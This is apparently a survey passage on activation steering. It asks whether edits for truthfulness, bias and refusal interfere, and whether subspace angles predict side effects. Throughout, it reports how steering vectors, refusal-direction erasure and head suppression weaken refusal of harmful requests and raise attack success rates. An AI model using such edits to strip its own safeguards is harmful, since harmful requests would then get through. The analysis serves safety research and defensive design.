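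A limit on total length would also explain much of the table from Subbiah and colleagues. They tuned each vector alone for the strongest expression that kept coherence at 75 or more. Two perpendicular vectors that are both at their limit add up to a vector 41 percent longer than either, so it is not surprising that applying them at separate layers produced incoherent text. The unit mean instead divides one shared strength among all the vectors, so each vector gets half as much in a set of four as in a pair. This kept the text coherent, but the averaging itself caused at least part of the loss of expression. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that the shared strength probably has to rise with the number of vectors.

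The studies also define success differently. When the two preferences were steered at separate layers in Llama, they scored 55.2 and 50.7 on average and lost an average of 18.9 points. Subbiah and colleagues count this as a significant drop. Under the criteria of Zeng and colleagues, a pair with those scores and that loss on each trait would count as constructive, because their categories allow a loss of up to 20 points and do not include coherence. Kang and colleagues compare combinations with written instructions, which a combination can beat even if each vector has lost part of its effect.

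Replacing one of the two steering vectors with a random vector of the same length could help separate the effects of strength and overlap. The random vector would push the activations as far as the original but would be nearly perpendicular to any given concept direction. If a trait's expression fell as much with a random partner as with a real one, overlap between the two concepts would not be the main cause. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this control, so their 40 failures may include pairs that were too strong in combination.

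## Do edits for truthfulness, bias and refusal disturb one another?

A developer who edits a model for truthfulness, bias and refusal wants all three edits to hold at once. But nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that apply one edit and measure its side effects on the other behaviours. Testing whether edits stack requires applying two edits to the same model and comparing the result with each edit alone, and few researchers have done this for any two of the three.

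### Truthfulness edits and refusal

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested two truthfulness edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Inference-time intervention (ITI), from Li and colleagues, adds truthful directions at selected attention heads. TruthX learns a truthful direction using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs activations. Both edits raised accuracy on TruthfulQA. On the AdvBench and StrongReject benchmarks, both also raised the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

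With ITI, the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models answered 26, 9 and 21 percent of AdvBench requests, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that larger models show the same trade-off. But they list no scores for the unedited models beside these figures, so it is unclear how much of each rate is due to ITI.

They then looked for the trade-off along a single direction. They trained a small add-on to the Llama 3 model on TruthfulQA questions with incorrect answers, which gave them a vector that pushes the model towards false answers. Subtracting the vector (negative strengths in the table) should make the model more truthful.

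| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no edit) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 11.7 points and attack success on AdvBench by 74. The damage to refusal came suddenly. Attack success rose by only 1.4 points between no edit and −2, then by another 66.5 between −2 and −4. The push grows in proportion to the strength, so the jump must come from how the rest of the model responds. The model seems to keep refusing until the push passes some threshold. Below that threshold, the edit is fairly safe but gains little truthfulness.

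The accuracy figures are hard to compare with other results. Elsewhere in the paper, the same unedited model scores 34.8 and 52.8 percent on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, so the 14.4 percent in the table must come from a different way of scoring.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that steering generally preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests but not of adversarial ones, with similar trends for edits that reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements). A truthfulness edit could therefore pass a safety test that uses only ordinary harmful requests, even if it has weakened refusal of adversarial ones.

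### More truthful, or more willing to answer?

The vector may change something more general than truthfulness, such as the model's willingness to answer. Safety-trained models decline some harmless questions, so an edit that made them refuse less often could raise both TruthfulQA accuracy and attack success.

One of Mahmoud and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. A safety-trained model declines to answer a question about race and crime, while a "truthful" reply gives crime rates for six groups. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably invented them. The reply is more forthcoming but unlikely to be more accurate.

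The vector was trained on wrong answers, not refusals, so adding it should make the model more willing to answer, if it affects willingness at all. Subtracting it should then have produced more refusals, but it produced fewer.

Counting refusals on TruthfulQA gives more direct evidence. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared truthfulness edits on six models. Besides ITI, they tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means at one layer, and spectral editing of activations (SEA), which uses projections. Their own method, IDEEA, chooses a direction for each input. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B and includes one of the two versions of IDEEA. Uninformative replies include refusals.

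| Edit | Truthful | Uninformative | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 37.0% | 36.5% |
| ITI | 95.7% | 45.1% | 30.6% |
| CAA | 92.4% | 17.0% | 15.4% |
| SEA | 98.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| IDEEA | 92.9% | 15.2% | 8.1% |

All four edits reduced refusals, as the willingness explanation predicts. (The paper's text says ITI's refusals rose to 31 percent, but its table shows a fall from 36.5 percent.) ITI still produced more uninformative replies overall.

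On Llama 3 8B, the model in Mahmoud and colleagues' main tests, ITI raised the share of truthful replies from 89.1 to 94.9 percent but lowered the share of informative ones from 79.2 to 72.4 percent. If ITI had made the model more likely to answer in general, its replies should have become more informative, so this probably does not explain all of ITI's effect on refusal, although the two teams may have used different settings. The explanation fits Gemma 2 9B better, because ITI raised that model's informative share from 73.2 to 90.9 percent and its truthful share by less than one percentage point.

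Strong steering may also weaken refusal, whatever the vector represents. Some of the harmful replies printed by Mahmoud and colleagues contain garbled phrases such as "I'm'd be happy", a sign that the edit was disrupting the text. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised attack success from 4 to 42 percent, and that such increases correlate with a vector's overlap with the refusal direction.

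Two further measurements would help separate these explanations. If a random vector of the same length weakened refusal as much as the truthfulness vector does, the vector's content would matter little. If refusals of harmless and harmful requests fell together as the strength of the edit increased, the vector would be better described as one for willingness to comply than for truthfulness.

### Shared attention heads

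Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that affect both hallucination and refusal. To find the hallucination heads, they switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer fell. If these drops are I_right and I_wrong, the head's score is

C = I_wrong − I_right

A positive score means switching off the head hurts the incorrect answer more than the correct one, so the head normally supports the incorrect answer. They found refusal heads the same way, by comparing a refusal with a harmful reply to the same request.

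The two sets of heads overlapped, and subtracting the vector weakened both. Suppressing the top 20 shared heads in the unedited model also raised attack success substantially.

The choice of requests probably exaggerates the vector's effect on refusal heads. Mahmoud and colleagues identified these heads using 157 harmful requests, which they selected because the model had answered them under the same vector. The vector was therefore almost certain to weaken refusal on those requests. Suppressing the shared heads shows that they matter for refusal, but not that their role in hallucination is the reason. Suppressing 20 refusal heads outside the overlap might have weakened refusal as much.

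Even if the concepts share heads, they may use different directions. Each head in Llama 3 8B outputs a 128-dimensional vector, so it could represent truthfulness and refusal along perpendicular directions. An edit could then change one without changing the other.

### Keeping fine-tuning out of a refusal subspace

Mahmoud and colleagues use this possibility to protect refusal during fine-tuning. They train a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, which lets them describe each output using a few features from a large set. They find the features that contribute most to refusals of harmful prompts and those that contribute most to wrong answers, and discard any that appear in both groups.

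The remaining refusal features span a subspace S. At each training step, the method removes the part of the gradient g that lies in S:

g becomes g − P_S g

Here P_S is the orthogonal projection onto S. The formula is an ordinary erasure, applied to the training update instead of to the activations.

The protection is only approximate, because Mahmoud and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate separately. For example, if S is the line through the origin and (1, 1), the projected gradient (1, −1) is perpendicular to it. But if the optimiser halves the second coordinate, the update becomes (1, −0.5), which has a component along S.

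They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions. They compared it with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Their method also uses LoRA. In a harder test, they mixed in harmful requests with harmful answers, equal to 10 percent of the original data.

| Training | Average accuracy, seven tasks | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
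|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| LoRA with protected subspace | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LoRA, harmful data added | 75.4% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| Protected subspace, harmful data added | 73.6% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

LoRA did little damage when trained on only harmless data, so there was little to protect against. In the harder and more convincing test, protecting the refusal features left AdvBench attack success at 4 percent, while protecting 100 random features per layer left it at 40 percent, so the benefit does not come merely from restricting the updates.

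The method did not reduce truthfulness either. With harmless data, it raised a multiple-choice TruthfulQA score from 34.8 to 36.5 percent, while LoRA alone lowered it to 33.2. Its average accuracy was also about 6 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper claims a 19-point gain because it gives the fine-tuning average as 56.2 percent, but the seven scores in its table average 68.7 percent.

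These experiments cover fine-tuning, not ITI, TruthX or the steering vector. For a steering vector v, the equivalent would be to add v − P_S v, which leaves every read-out in S unchanged at the point of the edit. This would reduce truthfulness by an amount that depends on how much of the useful part of v lies in S.

### What erasing refusal does to truthfulness

Erasing a refusal direction can lower TruthfulQA accuracy by more than Arditi and colleagues found. Wollschläger and colleagues measured losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points in seven models. They also tested a direction found by an optimisation that penalised changes to the model's replies to harmless instructions.

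| Model | Score with no edit | Loss with difference in means | Loss with optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimised direction removed refusal about as well as the difference in means did, but it damaged truthfulness less in every model. Some of the loss therefore comes from whatever the difference in means captures besides refusal. The rest may reflect a real link between refusal and truthfulness, or a better direction might reduce it further. The penalty used in the optimisation covered replies to harmless instructions in general and did not target truthfulness.

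Refusing to answer probably does not explain these losses. The unedited scores for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are within 0.1 points of a multiple-choice score that Mahmoud and colleagues report for the same models, which suggests that both teams used the same measure. That measure compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

A simple overlap between two directions does not easily explain both side effects. Let c be the cosine between the truthfulness and refusal directions. If adding the truthfulness direction lowers the refusal read-out, c must be negative. Erasing refusal changes the truthfulness read-out by

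−cr

where r is the refusal read-out before the edit. With a negative c, this change is positive whenever r is positive, so erasing refusal should increase truthfulness. It decreases truthfulness only when r is negative. With c = −0.3 and r = −2, for example, the truthfulness read-out falls by 0.6. TruthfulQA questions may have negative refusal read-outs, since most of them are harmless and zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Measuring r on those questions would test this explanation.

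The results may also depend on which truthfulness direction a researcher uses. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements and searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, erasing random mixtures of five directions changed every correct answer they tested. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing mixtures of two also changed every correct answer, but erasing mixtures of five changed only 27 percent.

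Some of these directions might affect refusal less than others. However, the search favours directions that, when added, make the model say "Yes" to false statements, so they may represent agreement as much as truth. A model more inclined to agree might also comply with more harmful requests.

### A benchmark of side effects

Bias edits have side effects too. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) applied edits for refusal, hallucination and bias, one at a time, to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used 18 datasets to measure nine areas of behaviour, including the three targets, reasoning, factual misconceptions, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user).

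They divided hallucination into intrinsic errors, which contradict a text given to the model, and extrinsic errors, which have no support in that text or the training data. They divided bias into implicit bias, such as choosing a stereotyped answer, and explicit bias, such as agreeing with a toxic statement about a group. For refusal, they tested only an edit that suppresses it, because earlier work had found that the opposite edit makes models refuse everything.

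Two of their five methods remove the activations' component along a difference in means, and one of these sets that component to its average for the contrasting texts instead of zero. Each of the other three adds a vector. Depending on the method, the vector is a difference in means on multiple-choice prompts, the main axis of variation among activations, or the main axis of variation among differences between random pairs of activations.

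With scores between 0 and 1, they define two measures:

effectiveness = average of (new score − old score)/(1 − old score), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (new score − old score)²), over the other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. Entanglement is the typical size of the side effects, whether good or bad. It can be low even when one behaviour changes a lot. If one of nine datasets changes by 30 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is only 10 points.

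The two erasure methods suppressed refusal with an effectiveness above 50 percent, except on Gemma. Bias edits stayed below 20 percent, possibly because the models already scored well. Siu and colleagues report several effects among the three targets:

- Suppressing refusal made Llama much more explicitly biased but had a negligible effect on this in Qwen.
- Reducing intrinsic hallucination in Llama weakened its refusal of harmful requests and made it far more explicitly biased. This happened even when the edit acted only on prompts that resembled its target.
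- Bias edits changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, reducing implicit bias could also increase explicit bias.

The result for hallucination edits supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding, with a different edit and a newer Llama model. The result did not hold generally, since most successful hallucination edits had small side effects. In Siu and colleagues' account, bias edits had their main side effects on hallucination and the other type of bias, not on refusal.

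Averaged over methods, entanglement for social behaviours and for moral and political judgement exceeded 10 percent in Llama and was about 5 percent in the other two models. For reasoning it was always below 2 percent. A developer who tested only general ability after an edit would miss most of these changes.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, edits for refusal and hallucination became more effective, but their entanglement often more than doubled. A similar filter might have ruled out the strongest settings in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment.

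### Averaging vectors for different biases

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) did combine edits, but all of them target bias. In the first version of the paper, they tuned nine steering vectors on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. Each vector targeted one kind of bias, such as age, race or religion. They then averaged the nine into a single vector, called an ensemble. The table gives accuracy on BBQ and on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The separate-vector scores are averages over the nine vectors, each applied alone.

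| Model | BBQ: no edit | BBQ: separate vectors | BBQ: ensemble | MMLU: no edit | MMLU: separate vectors | MMLU: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.6 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.7 | 86.1 | 86.9 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 |

The ensemble also beat the specialised vector on its own type of bias in 19 of 27 comparisons. This is surprising if the vectors represent separate concepts. If nine unit vectors all have the same cosine c with one another, adding their average changes each read-out by

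(1 + 8c)/9

At c = 0, each concept gets only 11 percent of its own vector's effect, compared with 56 percent at c = 0.5. Unless the researchers increased the strength to compensate, the vectors must share a large component, which averaging preserves. If the remaining parts of the vectors are unrelated to one another, their average is about a third as long as each part, which could explain why the ensemble lowered Mistral's MMLU score less. The ensemble's success is therefore better evidence that the vectors share a component than that nine different edits compose.

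That component may include a tendency to decline. In one BBQ question, the police stop a speeding car with two men in it, and the model has to say who was driving. The text does not identify the driver, but the unedited Llama model names one of the men. The steered model correctly chooses "Can't answer". A vector that only made the model more cautious would improve this answer too. Separate scores for questions where the text does identify the person would show whether the model had become less biased or only more cautious. If caution is part of the effect, it could conflict with a truthfulness edit that makes the model more willing to answer.

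The current version of the paper focuses on eight individually tuned vectors. Siddique and colleagues report average improvements on three bias benchmarks: 12.8 percent on BBQ, 8.3 percent on CLEAR-Bias and 1 percent on StereoSet. They tuned the vectors on BBQ, so much of the improvement there may not carry over to other measures of bias.

### From side effects to stacks

*Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing stacking, because it evaluates truthfulness together with bias, and instruction following together with refusal. MAT-Steer, another method for steering several attributes, covers truthfulness, toxicity and bias. Both methods are designed to make edits work together, so we learn less from them about edits that different people make separately.

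| Study | Edits applied at once | What the edits target | Other behaviours measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | One | Truthfulness | Refusal of harmful requests |
| Wang and colleagues | One | Truthfulness | Refusals on TruthfulQA |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | One | Refusal | Truthfulness |
| Siu and colleagues | One | Refusal, hallucination or bias | All the other areas |
| Siddique and colleagues, first version | Nine, averaged | Types of bias | General knowledge |
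| *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* | Several | Truthfulness and bias; instruction following and refusal | General ability |

To measure interference between edits A and B, a researcher needs four scores on the same test: y₀ with no edit, y_A and y_B with each edit alone, and y_AB with both. If the effects simply add up, y_AB equals y_A + y_B − y₀, so the interference is

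y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀

Mahmoud and colleagues' results include one such comparison, although they did not design it as a test of stacking. Adding the same vector twice at strength −2 is identical to adding it once at −4. A single edit at −2 raises the attack success rate on AdvBench from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. If the effects added up, two copies would raise it to 3.6 percent, but the measured rate at −4 is 68.7 percent.

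The changes to the activations add up exactly here, but their effects on behaviour do not. Edits for two different concepts could cause the same problem if each pushed the model partway towards the point where refusal breaks down. Each edit could then pass a safety test alone, but the two together could fail it.

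## How well do subspace angles predict interference inside a real model?

The angle between two concepts determines how an edit to one can change the read-out of the other at the layer where the edit acts. But the model produces its text many layers later, after nonlinear components have processed the edited activations, and the theorems on projections do not cover that processing. Several research groups have compared angles with measured side effects. In some experiments the angle accounts for about 90 percent of the differences in side effects between edits, and in others for almost none.

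### A close fit for refusal

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* contains the strongest evidence in favour of angles. Its researchers estimated steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six chat models, and measured the cosine between each vector and the model's refusal direction. They then varied each vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how quickly the attack success rate changed:

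slope = (rate at 1.5 − rate at −1.5)/3

For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicts this slope from the cosine. The table shows the fit for the type of adversarial prompt with the clearest effect. The last column shows how much of the vectors' effect disappeared when the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction. This figure is an average over three types of prompt.

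| Model | Change in slope when the cosine rises by 0.1 | Variance explained | Effect lost after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.1 points | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | −3.7 points | 87% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 points | 87% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −12.5 points | 85% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −18.1 points | 91% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −19.3 points | 88% | 19% |

In the five larger models, attack success rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it. The angles also matched the side effects on harmless requests. The Qwen models refused fewer of these requests with a self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, and more with a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along it.

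The fit is less decisive than the percentages suggest. The p-value of 0.696 for the smallest model implies that its line was fitted to only nine vectors, and the other lines were probably fitted to about as many. The cosines also fall into two groups, one positive and one negative. A line through the averages of two distant groups can explain most of the variance even if the cosines don't predict the order of the vectors within either group.

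The removal test shows how much of the effect passes through the overlap. Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction stops the vector from changing the refusal read-out at the layer where it acts. Most of the effect on attack success remained after this removal, so the overlap at that layer does not cause all of it. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the type of prompt used for the fitted lines, the average change in attack success fell only from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

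The cosine can therefore predict which vectors weaken refusal even if it is not the main reason they do. Vectors that point against the refusal direction may also contain other components that weaken refusal, and the cosine would then correlate with those components too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers two explanations for the remaining effect. Refusal may occupy several dimensions, so a vector at right angles to one refusal direction could still overlap with others. Later layers may also respond to the rest of the vector by writing along the refusal direction again.

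*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a similar result after removing one behaviour's direction from another's steering vector at every layer. The vector still produced its intended behaviour but could also still induce the other.

### A poor fit for erased subspaces

Sharma and colleagues tested erasures instead of additions, and angles did much worse. They assembled requests in five categories that a chat model might refuse: harmful, copyrighted, sexual, deceptive, and against a platform's policy. The prompts told the model to begin its answer with one of two words, for refusing or complying. The researchers defined a decision margin,

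margin = log P(refuse) − log P(comply)

and measured how it changed in every category when they erased the two-dimensional subspace of one.

| Model | Change in the erased category | Average change in the others | Change with a random subspace | Correlation between overlap and side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
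| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 0.21 |

Erasing a category's subspace changed that category's margin 147 to 319 times as much as erasing a random subspace did, so these subspaces matter to the model's decisions. But on average, the erasure changed the other categories' margins more than 90 percent as much as the category's own.

The overlap score, which averages the squared cosines of the principal angles, predicted the size of these side effects poorly. A straight line would explain 18, 3 and 4 percent of the variance, based on the squared correlations from the table. Among three larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.21 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, while a 24-billion-parameter Mistral showed a different pattern.

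The experiment may understate how well angles predict interference. All five categories share a signal for whether to refuse, which makes their subspaces look alike. Sharma and colleagues removed this signal before calculating the overlaps but left it in the subspaces they erased, so the angles they tested are not those between the erased subspaces. The correlation also depends on how many directions they treat as the shared signal. For Llama 3 8B, it was 0.54 with one direction, 0.43 with two and 0.02 with four.

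The large side effects are also less surprising than they would be for truthfulness and refusal, because all five categories are kinds of refusal and the experiment measures them through the same choice between two words. An edit that disturbs this choice will show up as a side effect in every category.

Sharma and colleagues use a second angle to account for more of the variation. It is the angle between the erased subspace and a decision subspace, which contains the two main axes of variation that correlate most closely with the margin. A category is strongly coupled to the decision if its subspace lies close to the decision subspace. Large side effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the erased one was also strongly coupled to the decision. Overlap alone was not enough, perhaps because two categories can share directions for a topic or tone that have little effect on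 whether the model refuses.

This pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B but was weak in Mistral 7B. It is also uncertain in the larger models, because one analysis in the paper's appendix links larger angles to stronger side effects, the opposite of what the main text reports.

The number of erased dimensions also affected interference. In Gemma 2 9B, erasing one dimension per category changed the category's own margin by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. With two dimensions the changes were 4.3 and 3.8, and with three they were 4.2 and 5.1. Adding the third dimension increased only the side effects, which became larger than the intended effect.

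### Symmetric angles and asymmetric effects

Side effects between two edits can be much stronger one way than the other. In Gemma 2 9B, Sharma and colleagues found that erasing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, while the reverse edits had little effect. The angle between A and B is the same in both directions, so any formula that uses only the angle must predict the same side effect both ways. Suppose editing A raises B by 0.4 and editing B lowers A by 0.2. The best shared prediction is the average, 0.1, which misses both values by 0.3 and has the wrong sign for one of them.

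Some asymmetry between erasures follows from the linear theory. Erasing u₁ changes the read-out on u₂ by −cr₁, and erasing u₂ changes the read-out on u₁ by −cr₂. With c = 0.5, r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1, these changes are −2 and −0.5. The angle is the same in both cases, but the first erasure removes four times as much from the activation. Predicting an erasure's effect therefore requires the read-outs as well as the angle.

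Unit vectors added at equal strength change each other's read-outs equally, so any asymmetry must arise later in the computation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report a lot of asymmetry in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They estimated vectors for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

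Between 33 and 50 percent of the possible side effects were statistically significant. When two behaviours affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of pairs. In the smaller Gemma model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

A simple linear example shows how this could happen. Suppose thoroughness and uncertainty have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at the layer of the edit, and later layers turn each activation (p, q) into

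(p − 0.5q, 0.8p + q)

Adding one unit of thoroughness raises the later thoroughness read-out by 1 and the later uncertainty read-out by 0.8. Adding one unit of uncertainty raises the later uncertainty read-out by 1 and lowers the later thoroughness read-out by 0.5. The cosine between the two directions is zero at the layer of the edit, so it doesn't predict either side effect.

Ong and colleagues tested predictions on behaviours they had left out of the fitting. The raw cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent. The cosine with the refusal direction was not positively correlated with the measured effect on refusal.

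This last result conflicts with the close fit in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, although both teams tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The choice of prompts may explain part of the conflict. The close fit came from harmful requests with adversarial wording, where a small steering effect could decide whether the model refused. Only one of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets was borderline harmful, and it included harmless requests, so refusal rates could change less. They also tested about five times as many vectors, so a few extreme cases are less likely to have determined their result.

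### Why right angles are not enough

Erasing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged at the point of the edit, but not necessarily in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the usual difference-in-means refusal direction and a second refusal direction they found perpendicular to it. They erased one and measured how strongly the other appeared at each layer for 128 harmful requests. In the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, erasing either direction weakened the other. Some components must therefore respond to one direction and write along the other, perhaps in several steps.

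They propose a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are independent in a set of layers if these equations hold at every layer in the set:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ erased, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ erased, μ)

The edited activations come from a run with the erasure also applied at the earlier layers, so the comparison includes indirect effects through nonlinear components.

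Real directions can usually meet this condition only approximately. A cosine is the read-out divided by the activation's length, and an erasure shortens the activation, so the cosine can rise even when the read-out stays the same. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the second axis. Erasing the first axis gives (0, 4), which has a cosine of 1, but the read-out is still 4. The change is small when the erased component is small relative to the activation. Erasing a component that is 10 percent of the activation's length raises the cosine by only about 0.5 percent.

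Wollschläger and colleagues therefore penalised squared changes in these cosines when searching for directions, and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing each additional direction weakened refusal further, although the gains became smaller. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such improvement. However, the independent directions all target a single behaviour, and the search used only the last token of harmful requests. Testing whether truthfulness and refusal directions are independent would require prompts for both.

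Representational independence depends on how the edited model behaves internally, so it can't be calculated from two vectors alone. Measuring it only requires running the model once on each prompt for each edit, without generating or judging any text.

### Is the ordinary angle the right one?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, raise a more basic objection, that training does not give the ordinary angle between two concepts a definite meaning. A language model has a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, called the unembedding vector. It turns its final activation λ into probabilities by taking inner products with these vectors:

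P(word) is proportional to exp(λ·γ)

Training depends only on the model's output probabilities. Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the inner products λ·γ unchanged, so the model produces the same text. But the angles between concepts can change. Suppose two concepts correspond to the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) between unembedding vectors. If A adds the second coordinate to the first, the differences become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart instead of 90.

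Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, defined as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all the combinations. The change from English to French is not separable from the change from English to Russian.

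To find one, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This assumption does not determine a unique answer, but they choose a simple one:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀCov(γ)⁻¹b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. This formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then measuring ordinary angles. LEACE also whitens, but with the covariance of activations, so the two methods can give different angles for the same pair.

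Park and colleagues also distinguish the vector that measures a concept from the vector that changes it. In their theory, a steering vector does not change a separable concept if it is perpendicular, in the ordinary sense, to the vector that measures that concept. Most experiments instead report the angle between two steering vectors.

This argument concerns the model's last step, but most edits act in the middle. Transformers usually rescale an activation by its size before a layer processes it, so applying an arbitrary matrix A there would change the computation. A better inner product also can't explain asymmetric effects, because every inner product is symmetric. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, a whitened cosine predicted side effects better than the raw cosine in both Gemma models, but generally worse in Qwen.

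The ordinary cosine may still be informative because of how models learn. Using a simplified model of next-word prediction, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent can represent independent concepts almost orthogonally, although the training objective does not require it.

The converse is less reliable, since orthogonal concepts are not necessarily independent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the kind of orthogonality Park and colleagues observed appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Even random directions are almost orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions.

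### Different directions with the same effect

Large angles can also make two edits look more separate than they are. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, including refusals about hate speech, crime, unclear questions and tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. As the strength rose, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, in similar proportions. The directions differed mainly in how the model phrased its refusal, for example as a moral objection or as a reminder that it is not human.

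The main results exaggerate this similarity, because the edits were so strong that the models usually refused nearly everything. Gemma refused between 93 and 100 percent of harmless requests with every direction, so the directions could differ very little on this measure. The paper's results at lower strengths are better evidence, and they show the same trade-off.

The differences between directions were clearer with erasure. In Qwen, erasing a single direction turned between 1 and 74 percent of refusals into answers, depending on the direction.

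A shared component would explain part of this contrast. If the directions had pairwise cosines of 0.5 and nothing else in common, each would equal 0.71 times a common direction plus 0.71 times a direction of its own. Adding any of them would raise the read-out along the common direction by 0.71 per unit of strength, so they would all push towards refusal equally. But if an activation lay along the common direction, erasing one of the eleven would remove only half of it, because 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5. This would explain the incomplete erasure, but not the large differences between directions or the nearly perpendicular pairs.

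The paper also used sparse autoencoders to break activations down into features. It found a small core of features that recur across the eleven kinds of refusal, and a larger set specific to particular topics or styles.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found evidence that steering vectors can share mechanisms even when the cosines between them are small. In two small models, they estimated refusal vectors at the same layer in three ways, one by a difference in means and two by training. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, or angles of 84 to 65 degrees.

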